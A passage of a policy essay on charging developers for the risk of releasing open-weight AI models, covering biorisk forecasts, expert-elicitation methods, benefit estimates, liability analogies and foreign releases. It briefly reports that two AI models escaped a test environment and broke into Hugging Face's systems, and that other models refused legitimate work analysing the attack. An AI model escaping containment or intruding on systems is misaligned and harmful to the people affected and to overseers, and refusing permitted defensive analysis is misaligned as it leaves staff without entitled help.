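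Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel object in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that OpenAI measured gpt-oss against a standard that keeps changing, relied on its own framework and had no outside oversight. This is a little harsh, because SecureBio ran some of the tests, but OpenAI alone decided how much risk was acceptable. Özcan and colleagues add that DeepSeek and Alibaba released similarly capable models within weeks without publishing comparable tests. Voluntary testing would therefore have provided figures for charging OpenAI but not the other two. A law could assume a high risk for any powerful model that no independent tester had examined, which would give releasers a reason to cooperate.

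### Worst cases and expected harm

Outside testers can work quickly enough to inform a charge. UK AISI and CAISI assessed K3 before Moonshot released the weights. K3 trailed the best closed models, but AISI warned against complacency and called the growing hacking ability of open models "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

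The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, by the Chinese organisations Concordia AI and Z.AI, treats worst-case fine-tuning as a necessary step before release and asks developers to consider the full range of versions that others might make. It leaves out the danger of AI escaping human control because the two organisations found no substantial evidence that open release increases this danger more than closed release does. A charge could reasonably leave it out for the same reason, though the evidence may change.

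A worst-case test measures the most dangerous derivative anyone could make, but a corrective charge should equal the expected harm from all derivatives. Suppose the worst possible derivative of a model would add a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of disaster, and there is a 10% chance that anyone with the skill and motive ever makes it. The added risk is then 1 in 10,000, so a releaser charged for the worst case would pay ten times too much. The 10% is a judgement about criminals and terrorists that cannot be obtained by testing the model.

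Less dangerous derivatives also add to the total risk, since there are far more of them. Ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data can unintentionally weaken a model's safeguards, and a test that only imitates skilled attackers won't measure this.

### Why tests go out of date

A released model can become more capable as the tools and fine-tuning methods available for it improve, even though its weights stay the same. Removing refusals and adding web browsing accounted for most of the gains in OpenAI's biology test. Wallace and colleagues expected that better tools could add more, such as software that lets a model divide a task among several copies of itself, or programs written for a particular field. Somebody who downloaded gpt-oss in 2025 can use the same weights with tools from 2026. Fine-tuning methods also improve and become cheaper, so an attack that needed OpenAI's own expertise may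 need only a public recipe a year later.

Large-scale further training can change a model far more, as it did when Moonshot turned K3 into K3.1 Pro. OpenAI's imagined attacker, with a budget of a few million dollars, would probably not have achieved as large a change. But a regulator who had set K3's charge in July, assuming that the model would never improve, would have been badly wrong.

Marginal risk can also fall when a better open model comes out. Suppose evaluators estimate from tests that a model adds a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of a $100 billion harm. The expected harm is $10 million a year, or $20 million over two years. If better tools double the risk in the second year, the right charge is $30 million. If a stronger open model replaces this one after the first year, the right charge is $10 million. The regulator has to guess which will happen unless the law allows a supplementary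 charge later, and by then the releaser may be unable to pay it.

### From test scores to probabilities

A few researchers have tried to turn test results into yearly probabilities, mostly for pandemics. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) estimates the risk that a lone attacker or a very small group engineers a virus and causes an epidemic. Righetti starts with the number of people who could make such a virus in a laboratory and subtracts those the authorities would stop. Righetti then multiplies the remainder by the share who would try in a given year, the chance that an attack grows into an epidemic (about 20%), and the deaths that would follow (about 2.5 million).

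Righetti then imagines future AI that teaches laboratory skills well enough for an extra 10 in every 100 science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and that also helps plan the attack. Without new safeguards, the yearly chance of such an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. That increase amounts to 12,000 expected deaths a year, or about $100 billion. Six experts and five superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts) gave somewhat lower estimates, of a rise from 0.1% to 0.6%.

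The 1.0% figure is very uncertain, with Righetti's 90% range running from 0.15% to 13%. The estimate is for AI in general, so no single release would be responsible for the whole increase.

The most widely cited survey is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. In 2025 it asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top forecasters how likely people were to cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert estimated 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists at troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Most participants did not expect AI to do this until after 2030, but o3 already matched a strong team when the institute and SecureBio ran the test. Righetti's estimates are not independent of the survey, because Righetti co-wrote the full paper, *Forecasting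 LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams, Righetti et al., 2025).

The median expert in the survey put the yearly risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza. The estimate fell to 0.4% if the law also required frontier models to have closed weights, developers adopted measures against tricks that defeat safeguards, and DNA companies had to screen their customers and orders. Together, these three measures removed 0.85 of the 0.95 percentage points that AI had added.

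The survey's published summary does not separate closed weights from the other measures, so the 0.85 cannot be attributed to closed weights alone. DNA screening might account for much of the effect, and it would protect people against derivatives too. The question also concerned requiring every frontier model to be closed, whereas a charge applies to one release at a time. Closing one model while several similar ones stayed open would achieve much less.

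A later survey shows more clearly how far people disagree. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people a similar question, counting outbreaks that killed 100,000 people or did a trillion dollars of damage. The median answer was again 0.3%, but a quarter of them said 0.005% or less and another quarter said 1% or more, which is at least 200 times as high.

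The 77 also predicted the results of a trial in which 153 novices spent eight weeks on laboratory tasks related to making a virus. Some had only the internet, while others also had AI models from summer 2025, several without their biological safeguards. The median forecast was that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the three main tasks. The actual results were 6.6% and 5.2%, or about five people and four people. With so few completions, the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit from AI, but it rules out anything like the forecast.

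Experts in the first survey underestimated how soon AI would do well on a written virology test, while forecasters in the second overestimated how much AI would help people in a laboratory. A regulator who estimates danger directly from test scores will therefore probably charge too much. Of the 65 people who answered again after seeing the results, 26 lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

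Part of the dispute is about tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and can't easily get from text. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) concluded that the available evidence did not support the popular fears. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that safety assessments rely too much on tacit knowledge as a barrier and so create a false sense of security. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb. The trial supports the sceptics on how much AI added in 2025. But it also found that around one novice in seventeen could finish the tasks with minimal instructions, so the barrier was not very high for a determined person even without AI.

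### A worked charge

For example, if a release adds a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of a $100 billion disaster and stays relevant for two years, the levy formula gives 1/10,000 × $100 billion × 2, or $20 million.

| Added chance of disaster per year | Charge |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | $2 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | $20 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | $200 million |

All three probabilities are defensible because forecasters disagree widely about the total risk of an outbreak. A $2 million charge would matter little to a well-funded laboratory, but a $200 million charge would stop many releases.

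The charge also depends on the size of the harm and how long the model stays relevant. At about $8 million per death, the value used in Righetti's figures, an epidemic that killed 100,000 people would cost more than $800 billion, and the middle charge would rise above $160 million. If a model carried the middle risk but stayed relevant for only a hundred days, as K3 did, its releaser would owe $2.7 million.

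If the regulator thinks the three probabilities in the table are equally likely, the charge should be the average of the three amounts, $74 million, rather than the middle one, because the average is the expected harm from publishing. Nine tenths of it comes from the highest estimate, so a releaser's bill would depend mostly on how seriously the regulator takes the most worried experts. Reporting a median, as is usual, hides this, because a few very high answers in the survey of 77 people would raise the average a lot without changing the median.

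### Paying experts for honest answers

If the charge depends on experts' estimates, the experts need a reason to say what they think. They cannot be paid for accuracy, because nobody can score a forecast of a disaster that will probably never happen. Trout would use the Bayesian Truth Serum, which Prelec published in 2004. Each expert answers a question and also predicts how the others will answer. Experts earn the most for answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted.

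For example, a regulator asks 100 experts whether a model's added yearly risk is above or below 1 in 10,000. The group predicts that 20% will say "above", and 35% do. The information score of an answer is the natural logarithm of its actual share divided by its predicted share. "Above" scores ln(35/20), or 0.56, and "below" scores ln(65/80), or −0.21. The experts who said "above" get a bonus, although they were in the minority. The method also rewards experts for accurately predicting the others' answers.

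Honest answers pay because people can infer something about others' views from their own. An expert who has seen a fine-tuned model do something alarming will suspect that some colleagues have seen it too, and that those who haven't will underestimate how many have. She therefore expects "above" to be more common than the group predicts, and expects to earn the most by giving that answer. This holds only if she believes that a large enough majority of the others will answer honestly.

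The method is cheap, and it lets developers report how risky they think a model is without disclosing how it works. But developers have a strong reason to understate the risk. A bonus of a few thousand dollars will not make a company honest if an underestimate could save it $180 million in fees. Trout suggests paying much larger bonuses or ignoring a developer's answers when calculating its own fee.

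Ignoring them still lets each developer raise its competitors' fees by exaggerating their risks. Trout sees this as useful because it makes it harder for developers to agree to keep all the estimates low. It is more worrying for a charge on open weights, because companies that sell access to closed models compete with free ones and would gain if the levy made free ones rarer. As a safeguard, Trout would have independent experts make up the vast majority of the panel, and a release levy would need that even more than Trout's general fee does.

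Participants could also agree on their answers in advance. Trout would fine them heavily for this and reward whistleblowers. Participants also could not poll experts themselves just before the official survey, because the method depends on each person predicting the others' answers from private knowledge. But sharing information seemed to help in the survey of 77, where participants' estimates of the outbreak risk moved much closer together after they saw one another's forecasts and the results of the trial. A regulator could collect paid answers first and hold the discussion afterwards, but would then have to decide which set of numbers to use.

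Another weakness of the method is that paying experts to be honest doesn't stop them from being wrong together, as they were about when AI would match virologists. Choosing better forecasters may help. Superforecasters, with a median forecast of 30%, came closest to the results of the laboratory trial, and virologists, with a median of 40%, did worst. Parry and colleagues caution that the groups were small. Trout writes that existing studies of the method agree with the theory but that the method needs more testing.

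### When the harm is larger than any company

A company may be able to afford an advance charge for the risk of a disaster even if it could never pay for the disaster itself, but the money collected would not cover the damage. If each release added a 1 in 10,000 annual risk of disaster for two years, the state would need to collect from 5,000 such releases to pay for one disaster. Taxpayers and victims would bear nearly all the loss, and the charge would be useful mainly for changing decisions before a disaster happened.

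If the probability is high, few companies could pay the charge. If one release caused the whole increase in Righetti's scenario, its releaser would owe about $100 billion for every year the model stayed relevant. A charge that large amounts to a ban, which is the correct result if the estimate is right. But a legislature that wants to stop such releases would do better to limit the capabilities of open models, because people could then debate the limit openly instead of arguing about a figure from a survey. Extinction also calls for a limit, because it has no sensible price.

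Gabriel Weil has proposed another way to deal with harm nobody could pay for. Courts would award punitive damages for smaller accidents related to the uninsurable risk, so that a company pays extra when a lesser failure shows that a disaster was possible. An advantage is that courts would have evidence of the risk before charging for it. Trout objects that the proposal may violate the constitutional right to due process, that related accidents may be hard to find, and that juries would estimate the connection badly. With open weights, the victim of the smaller accident would also first have to show which model was involved.

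### When a rough price is better than none

An estimate that may be wrong by a factor of ten can still be worth using. If the charge is too low, some releases that do more harm than they are worth to the releaser still go ahead, but fewer than with no charge, so any charge below the true harm is an improvement. If the charge is too high, it stops releases that are worth more than the harm they would do, which can easily be worse than charging nothing.

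Suppose releasers' gains from publishing are spread evenly from zero to at least $200 million. The cost of a wrong charge then grows with the square of the error, because a larger error affects more releases and does more damage in each. Suppose also the true harm of a release is equally likely to be $2 million, $20 million or $200 million. The table shows the average cost of the mistakes each charge would cause, with the cost of charging nothing set at 100.

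| Charge | Average cost of mistakes |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 |
| $2 million | 98 |
| $20 million | 81 |
| $74 million | 59 |
| $200 million | 177 |

Charging the average estimate works best, and any charge below twice the average, or $148 million here, is better than none. A regulator who is unsure should therefore not pick the highest estimate to be safe. The table assumes that a charge affects only whether a company publishes. If the charge also rewarded the company for removing dangerous training data, a rough price would do better than the table shows. The table also leaves out the release's value to other people, which lowers the right charge, sometimes to zero.

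A rough price makes most sense for the few models that testers have shown to be well ahead of other open models at something dangerous, because the harm from those is unlikely to be trivial. Thousands of other models probably add almost no risk, and a rough price makes least sense for them because even $2 million would be far more than twice the harm.

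## Whether a charge would discourage open release

Even an accurate charge for harm would stop some releases that do more good than harm, because most of the good goes to people who never pay the releaser. Legal scholars have debated this problem for AI liability, and much of that debate applies to a charge due at release. The size of the problem depends on how much open models are worth to people other than the releaser and on which releasers would stop publishing.

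### Paying for all of the harm and little of the benefit

A releaser that gives its weights away can't pass a charge on to the people who use them. It can try to earn the money elsewhere. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) lists hosting, adapting models for particular customers and selling agents as ways such companies make money. But other companies can host the same weights without paying the charge, so they can undercut the releaser.

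Ramakrishnan objects that strict liability, like a charge equal to the harm, does not account for the benefits to outsiders. He thinks the problem is especially bad for general-purpose models because they have so many uses that nobody pays the developer for. He mentions independent safety research, privacy and less concentrated market power as benefits of open release.

An old reply is that a business that can't pay for the damage it causes ought to close. Ramakrishnan quotes an English court ruling of 1880, which held that if the reward from using a dangerous machine won't cover the damage, the machine "ought to be suppressed". That reasoning works when the owner's reward is the machine's whole benefit, but not for something like a vaccine, which also protects people who never bought it. Ramakrishnan thinks liability has probably driven some useful vaccines off the market, and cites a legal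 scholar's finding that vaccine research flourished after Congress shielded manufacturers from liability.

Shavell, whom Ramakrishnan quotes, has a better reply. He would keep strict liability and add a subsidy equal to the benefits that other people receive. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, agrees and suggests grants, tax credits and prizes, noting that Congress already spends billions on them. Weil considers excusing developers from liability for the harm they do a poorly targeted subsidy, because it would be worth most to those whose models did the most harm. Weil accepts it only if making developers bear the risk would reduce benefits by more than it reduced harm, and if the government had no more precise way to reward those benefits.

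Ramakrishnan argues that nobody could calculate the subsidy. He doubts that a government could do this even for cars, and the uses of a general-purpose model are much harder to predict. He also argues that a general subsidy doesn't affect decisions about particular abilities. Suppose a user who probably means no harm asks for code that could be used to hurt somebody. A developer that must pay for any misuse does better if its model refuses, however much money it receives for developing models in general. Only a subsidy for providing that ability in those circumstances would help, and he thinks a legislature is unlikely to create one.

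### What carries over to a charge in advance

The first answer applies to an upfront charge as much as to liability. A charge makes the subsidy easier to administer, because the regulator can deduct the benefits from the bill, but the benefits are still just as hard to estimate.

Whether a charge discourages releasers from including particular abilities in a model depends on how the regulator calculates it. A flat fee is the same whether or not the model can write dangerous code, so it gives the releaser no reason to remove that ability. A charge based on measured risk can lead the releaser to remove too much. Suppose that removing hacking material from a model would prevent $8 million of harm and lower the charge by the same amount. It would also cost the releaser $1 million in lost customers and cost security staff at other companies $15 million in lost help. The releaser would gain $7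 million by removing the material, but society as a whole would lose $8 million. A $30 million subsidy for publishing the model wouldn't change this, because the releaser would get it either way. To make the releaser account for the loss to security staff, the subsidy would have to fall by $15 million if the material were removed.

A similar loss occurred in July 2026, although no charge was involved. According to Brookings, two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face's staff first asked Claude models to help analyse the attack, but the models refused much of the work because their safeguards didn't distinguish studying an attack from launching one. The staff then worked out how the intrusion had happened with help from a compressed version of GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Z.ai presumably earned nothing from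 this, and a charge on hacking ability would have given it a reason to make the model less useful for such work.

A charge that is good at rewarding caution is, for the same reason, likely to suppress useful abilities. The problem is worst for hacking, where attackers and defenders need much the same skills. It is much smaller for biological weapons, because few people outside specialised laboratories lose anything when a model is less capable in this area.

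Shavell's *Corrective Taxation versus Liability* argues that a tax, such as this charge, can't reflect everything that affects the expected harm, whereas a court only has to measure the harm that happened. Liability loses its effect when the people responsible escape being sued, as they often do with open weights. That favours the charge, but an imprecise charge will also deter some releasers whose models are safer than the formula implies.

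### What open models are worth to other people

Casper and colleagues list innovation, safety and security research, flexible use and wider access among the benefits of open weights. Economists have mostly measured only the money people save.

*The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) provides the most useful estimate. It uses data from OpenRouter, a service that lets customers use many companies' models through one interface and handles just under 1% of the market. Open models processed about 20% of the text on OpenRouter, at prices about 84% below those of closed models. The study covered five months of 2025, according to MIT Sloan.

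Nagle and Yue then estimated that customers would have saved another $24.8 billion in 2025 if they had switched from closed models wherever an open one was both cheaper and better on benchmarks. This assumes that the rest of the market resembled OpenRouter. They also estimated that current users of open models would lose $350 million to $1.23 billion if they had to use closed ones. A charge should take account of the second estimate, because the first is a benefit that people chose not to take, perhaps for good reasons such as the cost of switching or distrust of foreign models.

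These figures are already old. Tunguz reports in *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models* that open models' share of the text on OpenRouter had risen to 69.1% in 2026. Their share of the whole market is probably lower, because OpenRouter's customers are unusually willing to change models. The saving on each use may have shrunk, since Tunguz reports that by July the typical leading open model cost only about 15% less than OpenAI's GPT-5.2.

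Open models may also help people who never use them. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) describes them as restraining closed companies' prices because customers could switch, even if few do. It gives the example of DeepSeek-V3, which performed about as well as GPT-4o at roughly a twentieth of the price. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, found that prices fell about 600-fold between 2020 and 2026, and that competition replaced better technology as the main cause around May 2024. But closed companies also compete with one another, so open models account for only part of the fall.

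A lower price also doesn't by itself benefit society. Suppose a closed company charges a customer $10 for work that costs it $4, and an open model does the same work for $4. The customer saves $6, the closed company loses $6 of profit, and society is no better off. Society gains when people who wouldn't have paid $10 will pay $4. There may be many such people, since *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, found that open models dominate cheap, high-volume work while closed ones handle the more valuable tasks.

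Nagle and Yue's second figure is inflated by money that customers gain and closed companies lose, but it also omits the value of fine-tuning, use on people's own computers and whatever other developers learn from the weights. Nagle and Yue think these benefits could be worth more than the savings they measured, but nobody has measured them.

### Deducting the benefits

The earlier $20 million charge was for a release that added a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of a $100 billion disaster for two years. To correct it for benefits, the regulator would deduct E, the value to other people, from H, the expected harm:

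net charge = H − E

Suppose the model accounts for 5% of the value of open models. A regulator might estimate that share from records like those in *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025), which cover weekly downloads of 851,000 models, though downloads are a poor measure of value. At Nagle and Yue's lower figure of $350 million a year, 5% over two years is $35 million. The net charge is then minus $15 million, so the state would owe the releaser money. The charge becomes a subsidy whenever the benefit to others exceeds the harm.

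| Added chance of disaster per year | Expected harm | After deducting $35 million of benefits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | $2 million | Subsidy of $33 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | $20 million | Subsidy of $15 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | $200 million | Charge of $165 million |
| Average of the three | $74 million | Charge of $39 million |

At Nagle and Yue's higher figure, the benefit would be $123 million, and even the average charge would become a subsidy. So the available evidence doesn't settle whether the releaser of a model like this one should pay a charge or receive a subsidy.

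Since the charge covers only marginal risk, the regulator should deduct only the benefit that the release adds. If a nearly identical open model is already available, both the added risk and the added benefit are small. A releaser that compared its added harm with its total benefit would almost always seem to deserve a subsidy.

Some effects of open release are hard to classify as benefits or harms. Economists usually count it as a benefit when other developers learn from a release, but Weil gives an example in which it does harm. Meta publishes a model, Chinese laboratories learn from it and catch up, and OpenAI responds by rushing out something dangerous. No court would hold Meta liable for that, and Weil thinks such cases may justify regulating open release directly.

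A government could save the $15 million subsidy by never letting the net charge fall below zero, and a releaser that gains anything from publishing would still publish. But releasers of the most useful models would then have no financial reward for caution. Suppose the releaser could filter its training data for $1 million and halve the expected harm to $10 million. Without the floor, filtering would raise its subsidy from $15 million to $25 million, so it would filter. With the floor, it would pay no charge either way, so it would not spend the $1 million. A regulator that wanted the floor would therefore need a separate rule requiring such precautions.

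A government should not simply pay for openness either. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) uses a mathematical model to examine what happens when a law forces a leading developer to open its model. Depending on the circumstances, society gains, loses or is unaffected. It can lose when the developer responds by raising its licence fee, if the higher fee discourages other companies from building on the model at first and this outweighs their later gains. This result concerns compulsory openness, but it is a reason to tie a subsidy to actual benefits.

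### The industry letter

In July 2026, while Washington was debating a ban on open weights, companies published an open letter against restrictions. The first version, on NVIDIA's website, had 25 signatories. A later version, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), has more than 200.

Most of the signatories sell something that people buy more of when models are free. NVIDIA, AMD and Intel make chips. Microsoft, Amazon and CoreWeave rent out computing power, and Dell sells servers. Together AI and Fireworks AI charge for running open models, and Andreessen Horowitz invests in start-ups that use them. Meta and Mistral publish open models themselves. A few signatories are non-profits, such as Mozilla and EleutherAI. OpenAI and Google, which sell closed models and also publish open ones, signed after the first 25. Anthropic is not on either list.

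The signatories argue that open weights let businesses and universities use advanced AI without training a model from scratch, create competition at every level, and let customers keep control of their data. They concede that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse", but respond that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that outsiders can find flaws in open models. They want protections tied to demonstrated harms, which would presumably rule out a charge based on a forecast. They also want more public support for computing power and shared training data. That support would make models in general cheaper to build, so it would be the kind of subsidy that Ramakrishnan thinks leaves in place the incentive to remove useful abilities.

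Much of what the signatories say about benefits agrees with the research, and their financial interest doesn't make them wrong. But that interest weakens the claim that nobody can pay the releaser for those benefits. Suppose a start-up would gain $12 million from publishing a model and faces a $20 million charge. If the release would bring a chip maker $30 million in extra sales, the chip maker could pay half of the charge and both would be better off. This arrangement works for a few very large companies but badly for the hundreds of smaller ones, each of which would prefer the others to pay.

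### What happened to medical implants

No country has charged releasers, so there is no direct evidence of how they would respond. The closest natural experiment concerns medical implants, where patients sued suppliers of a general-purpose material over a product someone else had made.

*When does product liability risk chill innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) describes the lawsuits DuPont faced over jaw implants that contained its polymer. Vitek, an American company, made the implants in the 1980s, using about five cents' worth of the polymer in each. The implants began to break up inside patients, and Vitek went bankrupt in 1990. Patients then sued DuPont, which had the money to pay damages. DuPont won every case that went to trial, but the 651 lawsuits took ten years and cost it more than $40 million. DuPont had earned a few thousand dollars from the polymer. Patients also sued the suppliers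 of silicone for breast implants.

DuPont stopped supplying material for permanent implants, including heart valves and pacemakers, and several other large suppliers also left the market. In a survey at the time, about 60% of suppliers were unwilling to sell to implant makers, mainly because they feared lawsuits. Implants brought the polymer industry only about 0.005% as much revenue as its other markets, so leaving cost it almost nothing.

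Galasso and Luo compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices, using applications from 1985 to 1995. They left out jaw and breast implants to measure the effect on products that hadn't caused the lawsuits. After 1990, implant patenting fell by 36% relative to the other devices. The fall was about 18% among the six companies with the most patents and up to 38% among others. Applications to sell new high-risk implants fell by about half. American companies cut their implant patenting more than foreign ones did, and foreign companies could more easily buy from foreign suppliers. This suggests that the shortage of materials was an important cause, not just lower demand from worried patients. Patenting of the polymers themselves didn't fall, even at DuPont.

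For four common types of implant, Galasso and Luo put the value of the lost devices at between $4.1 billion and $11.9 billion a year. They stress that the estimate is illustrative and doesn't fully allow for the injuries that some of those devices would have caused.

In 1998 Congress passed the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act, which protects suppliers of implant materials from lawsuits if their material isn't defective and they take no part in designing, testing or making the implant. Implant patenting gradually returned to its old level relative to other devices over the next four or five years. It never rose above that level to make up for the missing years, so companies seem to have abandoned inventions instead of postponing them. The law may not have been the only cause of the recovery, because implant makers had also found new suppliers and offered the old ones better insurance.

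Galasso and Luo name AI as a field where the same thing could happen, and the two cases are closely alike. A model is a general-purpose input, many of the people who build on it couldn't pay for a serious accident, and the releaser earns little from any one use. Open weights are more vulnerable in one respect, because a releaser can't avoid the riskiest users without withholding the weights from everyone, while DuPont could refuse implant makers and keep selling to its other customers.

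Open releasers are less vulnerable than DuPont in another respect. DuPont feared lawsuits that could come at any time and cost any amount, and it left the market even though it kept winning them. A charge is a single known sum, and a releaser that expects to gain more than that from the release will pay it. This is an argument for a charge instead of strict liability, but not in addition to it.

Lawsuits don't always have such wide effects. Galasso and Luo cite two earlier studies, one of them their own, in which more liability generally went with more research, partly because companies looked for safer designs. Their later paper, *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, finds that lawsuits against device makers reduced the number of new products across the whole litigated category but didn't reduce patenting or affect other categories. The lawsuits of the 1990s affected all implants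 because they reached suppliers that many manufacturers shared.

The 1998 law would be hard to copy for open weights. It protected DuPont, but patients could still sue the implant makers. If a law protected releasers in the same way, people harmed by an anonymously made derivative would have nobody to sue. A legislature could combine the protection with a charge, so that the releaser pays a fixed amount into a fund and victims can sue it only if it was careless.

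### The fight over SB 1047

California's SB 1047 came closer than any other bill to making developers answer for derivatives, and the argument over it shows how releasers might react to a charge. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). Fei-Fei Li, a prominent AI researcher and start-up founder, wrote that it would harm American innovation (Fortune, 2024). While the legislature was considering the bill, Andrew Ng, another well-known researcher, argued that liability should apply only to products built for particular needs, not to the base models underneath them. Ramakrishnan calls this view indefensible.

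Open-weight developers worried most about the duty of care over derivatives. A separate duty to be able to shut models down covered only models the developer directly controlled, so developers would not have had to switch off copies on other people's computers.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024 for reasons that weren't mainly about open source. The Office of the Governor of California's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) begins by noting that the state is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), Newsom said the bill could give the public a "false sense of security" because it covered only large, expensive models and ignored smaller specialised ones. He also objected that it did not consider whether people used a model in a high-risk setting, for important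 decisions or with sensitive data.

Supporters of SB 1047 thought its burden was lighter than critics claimed. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that the bill mostly required developers to have a safety policy, publish it and follow it. After the veto, the office of Senator Wiener, the bill's author, said that voluntary commitments can't be enforced and that companies now faced no binding restrictions.

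Newsom's complaint about size is a good argument against basing a charge on training computation. His preferred alternative, which is based on where a model is used, would be hard to apply to open weights because the releaser doesn't know where people will use them. It could work for a tax on companies that run AI in hospitals or banks, but not for one that the releaser pays before anyone has downloaded the model.

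The opposition to SB 1047 is weak evidence that developers would have stopped releasing open models. Companies that mostly sold closed models also opposed the bill, and it was vetoed, so nobody found out what releasers would have done. A charge might well deter more releases than the bill would have, because even careful developers would owe it.

### Which releasers would stop

Companies differ in why they give their models away. *Competing for the Future of AI* (Jamison and Yu, 2026) uses Hugging Face data to estimate what releasers gain by being more open. It finds that the immediate benefits cover less than half of the immediate costs. Companies apparently accept the loss because other people's derivatives teach them how to improve their next model, which then attracts more users. Among the four largest releasers studied, only Alibaba's Qwen had a clearly detectable short-run gain. The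 estimates for Meta, DeepSeek and Mistral could not be distinguished from zero.

Jamison and Yu inferred these benefits from the companies' own choices, assuming the choices were sensible, and they had only 28 months of data. But if they are right, releasers already accept a loss in the hope of later gains, and a charge would add to that loss. Suppose open release costs a company $30 million now, brings in $12 million now and should bring in $25 million later. The company expects to gain $7 million from the release, so a charge of $8 million would be enough to deter it.

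Universities would be the easiest to deter, because they earn little from a release and have no later product to recover the charge from. Even a $2 million charge would probably end most of their releases, but an exemption for low-risk models would cover nearly all of them.

Start-ups have more to gain from open release than larger companies do, but less cash to pay a charge. Publishing weights helps a company like Mistral win customers from larger rivals, so it would pay the charge if it could. But according to Brookings, investors have put far less money into open-weight companies than into OpenAI and Anthropic, and the charge would be due before the model had earned anything. Letting a start-up pay over several years would help, though the state would lose any unpaid amount if the company failed.

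Large companies could easily afford $20 million but might choose not to pay it. DuPont was far richer than the implant makers, yet it left the market because it earned so little there. Open release is a side activity for Meta or Google but not for Moonshot, so a large company might stop releasing open models over a charge that a determined start-up would borrow money to pay.

A charge based on added risk would be highest for the best open model available, because that model adds the most to what people can already do. Outsiders probably also gain the most from it. Jamison and Yu found that companies already become less open as their models approach the frontier, and a charge would give them another reason to be less open.

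### Whether closed release would replace open release

A developer that decides not to release a model's weights can usually sell access to the model instead. OpenAI published GPT-1 openly and later became secretive. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) recounts that Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder, gave the danger of open release as a reason for the change, and that other observers noted it came just as the models became worth selling.

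A charge can discourage open release even if it is much smaller than the releaser's gain from publishing, because the releaser can sell access to the model instead. Suppose a company would gain $12 million by publishing its model and $10 million by selling access to it. A $3 million charge on publishing would make selling access more profitable.

But society also loses less, because people can still use the model. Take the release with $20 million of expected harm and $35 million of benefits to others. Suppose a closed version would do $4 million of harm, since the company can watch for misuse, and would bring other people $22 million of benefits. Closing the model prevents $16 million of harm, while other people lose $13 million and the company loses $2 million, so society is $1 million better off. The correct charge for publishing is the difference in harm minus the difference in benefits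 to others, or $3 million, which leads the company to make the right choice and keep the model closed. When the alternative was not offering the model at all, the same release seemed to deserve a $15 million subsidy.

The right charge therefore depends on what the releaser would do if it didn't release the weights, which the regulator can only guess. A company that already sells closed models would probably sell access to this one. A university probably wouldn't, so the public would be unable to use its model.

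Closed access is also a better substitute for open weights in some uses than in others. Someone who wants a cheap summary of a document can buy it from a closed-model company for a little more. A rescue drone may need answers faster than a distant server can send them, and a hospital may not be allowed to send patients' records to such a server. Researchers who study how a model works internally need the weights themselves. Some of these users could switch to an older or foreign open model.

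A developer could preserve part of the research benefit by giving the weights only to selected universities and companies, which Ramakrishnan calls structured release. A charge that applied only to public release would encourage this. Researchers at well-known institutions would lose little, while hobbyists and start-ups unknown to the developer would lose access to the weights.

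## Collecting the charge from foreign and anonymous releasers

Most of the releasers that would owe the largest charges are in China. Chinese laboratories have published the strongest open-weight models since 2025, according to Ferrari's *The best AI you can own is Chinese* (2026). In mid-July 2026 the best were GLM-5.2, DeepSeek's V4 and MiniMax's M3, all Chinese, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 joined them within weeks. The strongest Western model, Inkling, trailed them. Its developer, the American start-up Thinking Machines Lab, has disclosed that some of its training drew on an earlier Moonshot model.

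### Leakage

Economists call it leakage when a rule in one country moves an activity to another, as when a carbon tax closes a steelworks and a foreign one makes the steel instead. Customs officers can add the charge to imported steel at the border, but model weights are downloaded and don't pass through customs.

Suppose a domestic release would do $20 million of expected harm, bring other people $10 million of benefits and earn its releaser $4 million. Society is $6 million better off without it, and a charge of $10 million, the harm minus the benefits to others, stops it. Now suppose a foreign model of similar strength is available, and a share s of the users, harmful and harmless alike, would switch to it. In millions of dollars, stopping the domestic release then gains society

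(1 − s) × (20 − 10) − 4

If no users switch, the gain is the original $6 million. If 60% switch, the gain is zero, and if 90% switch, society loses $3 million. The real share is probably high, since the foreign file is also free. Fraudsters may be more willing to switch than companies, some of which avoid Chinese models.

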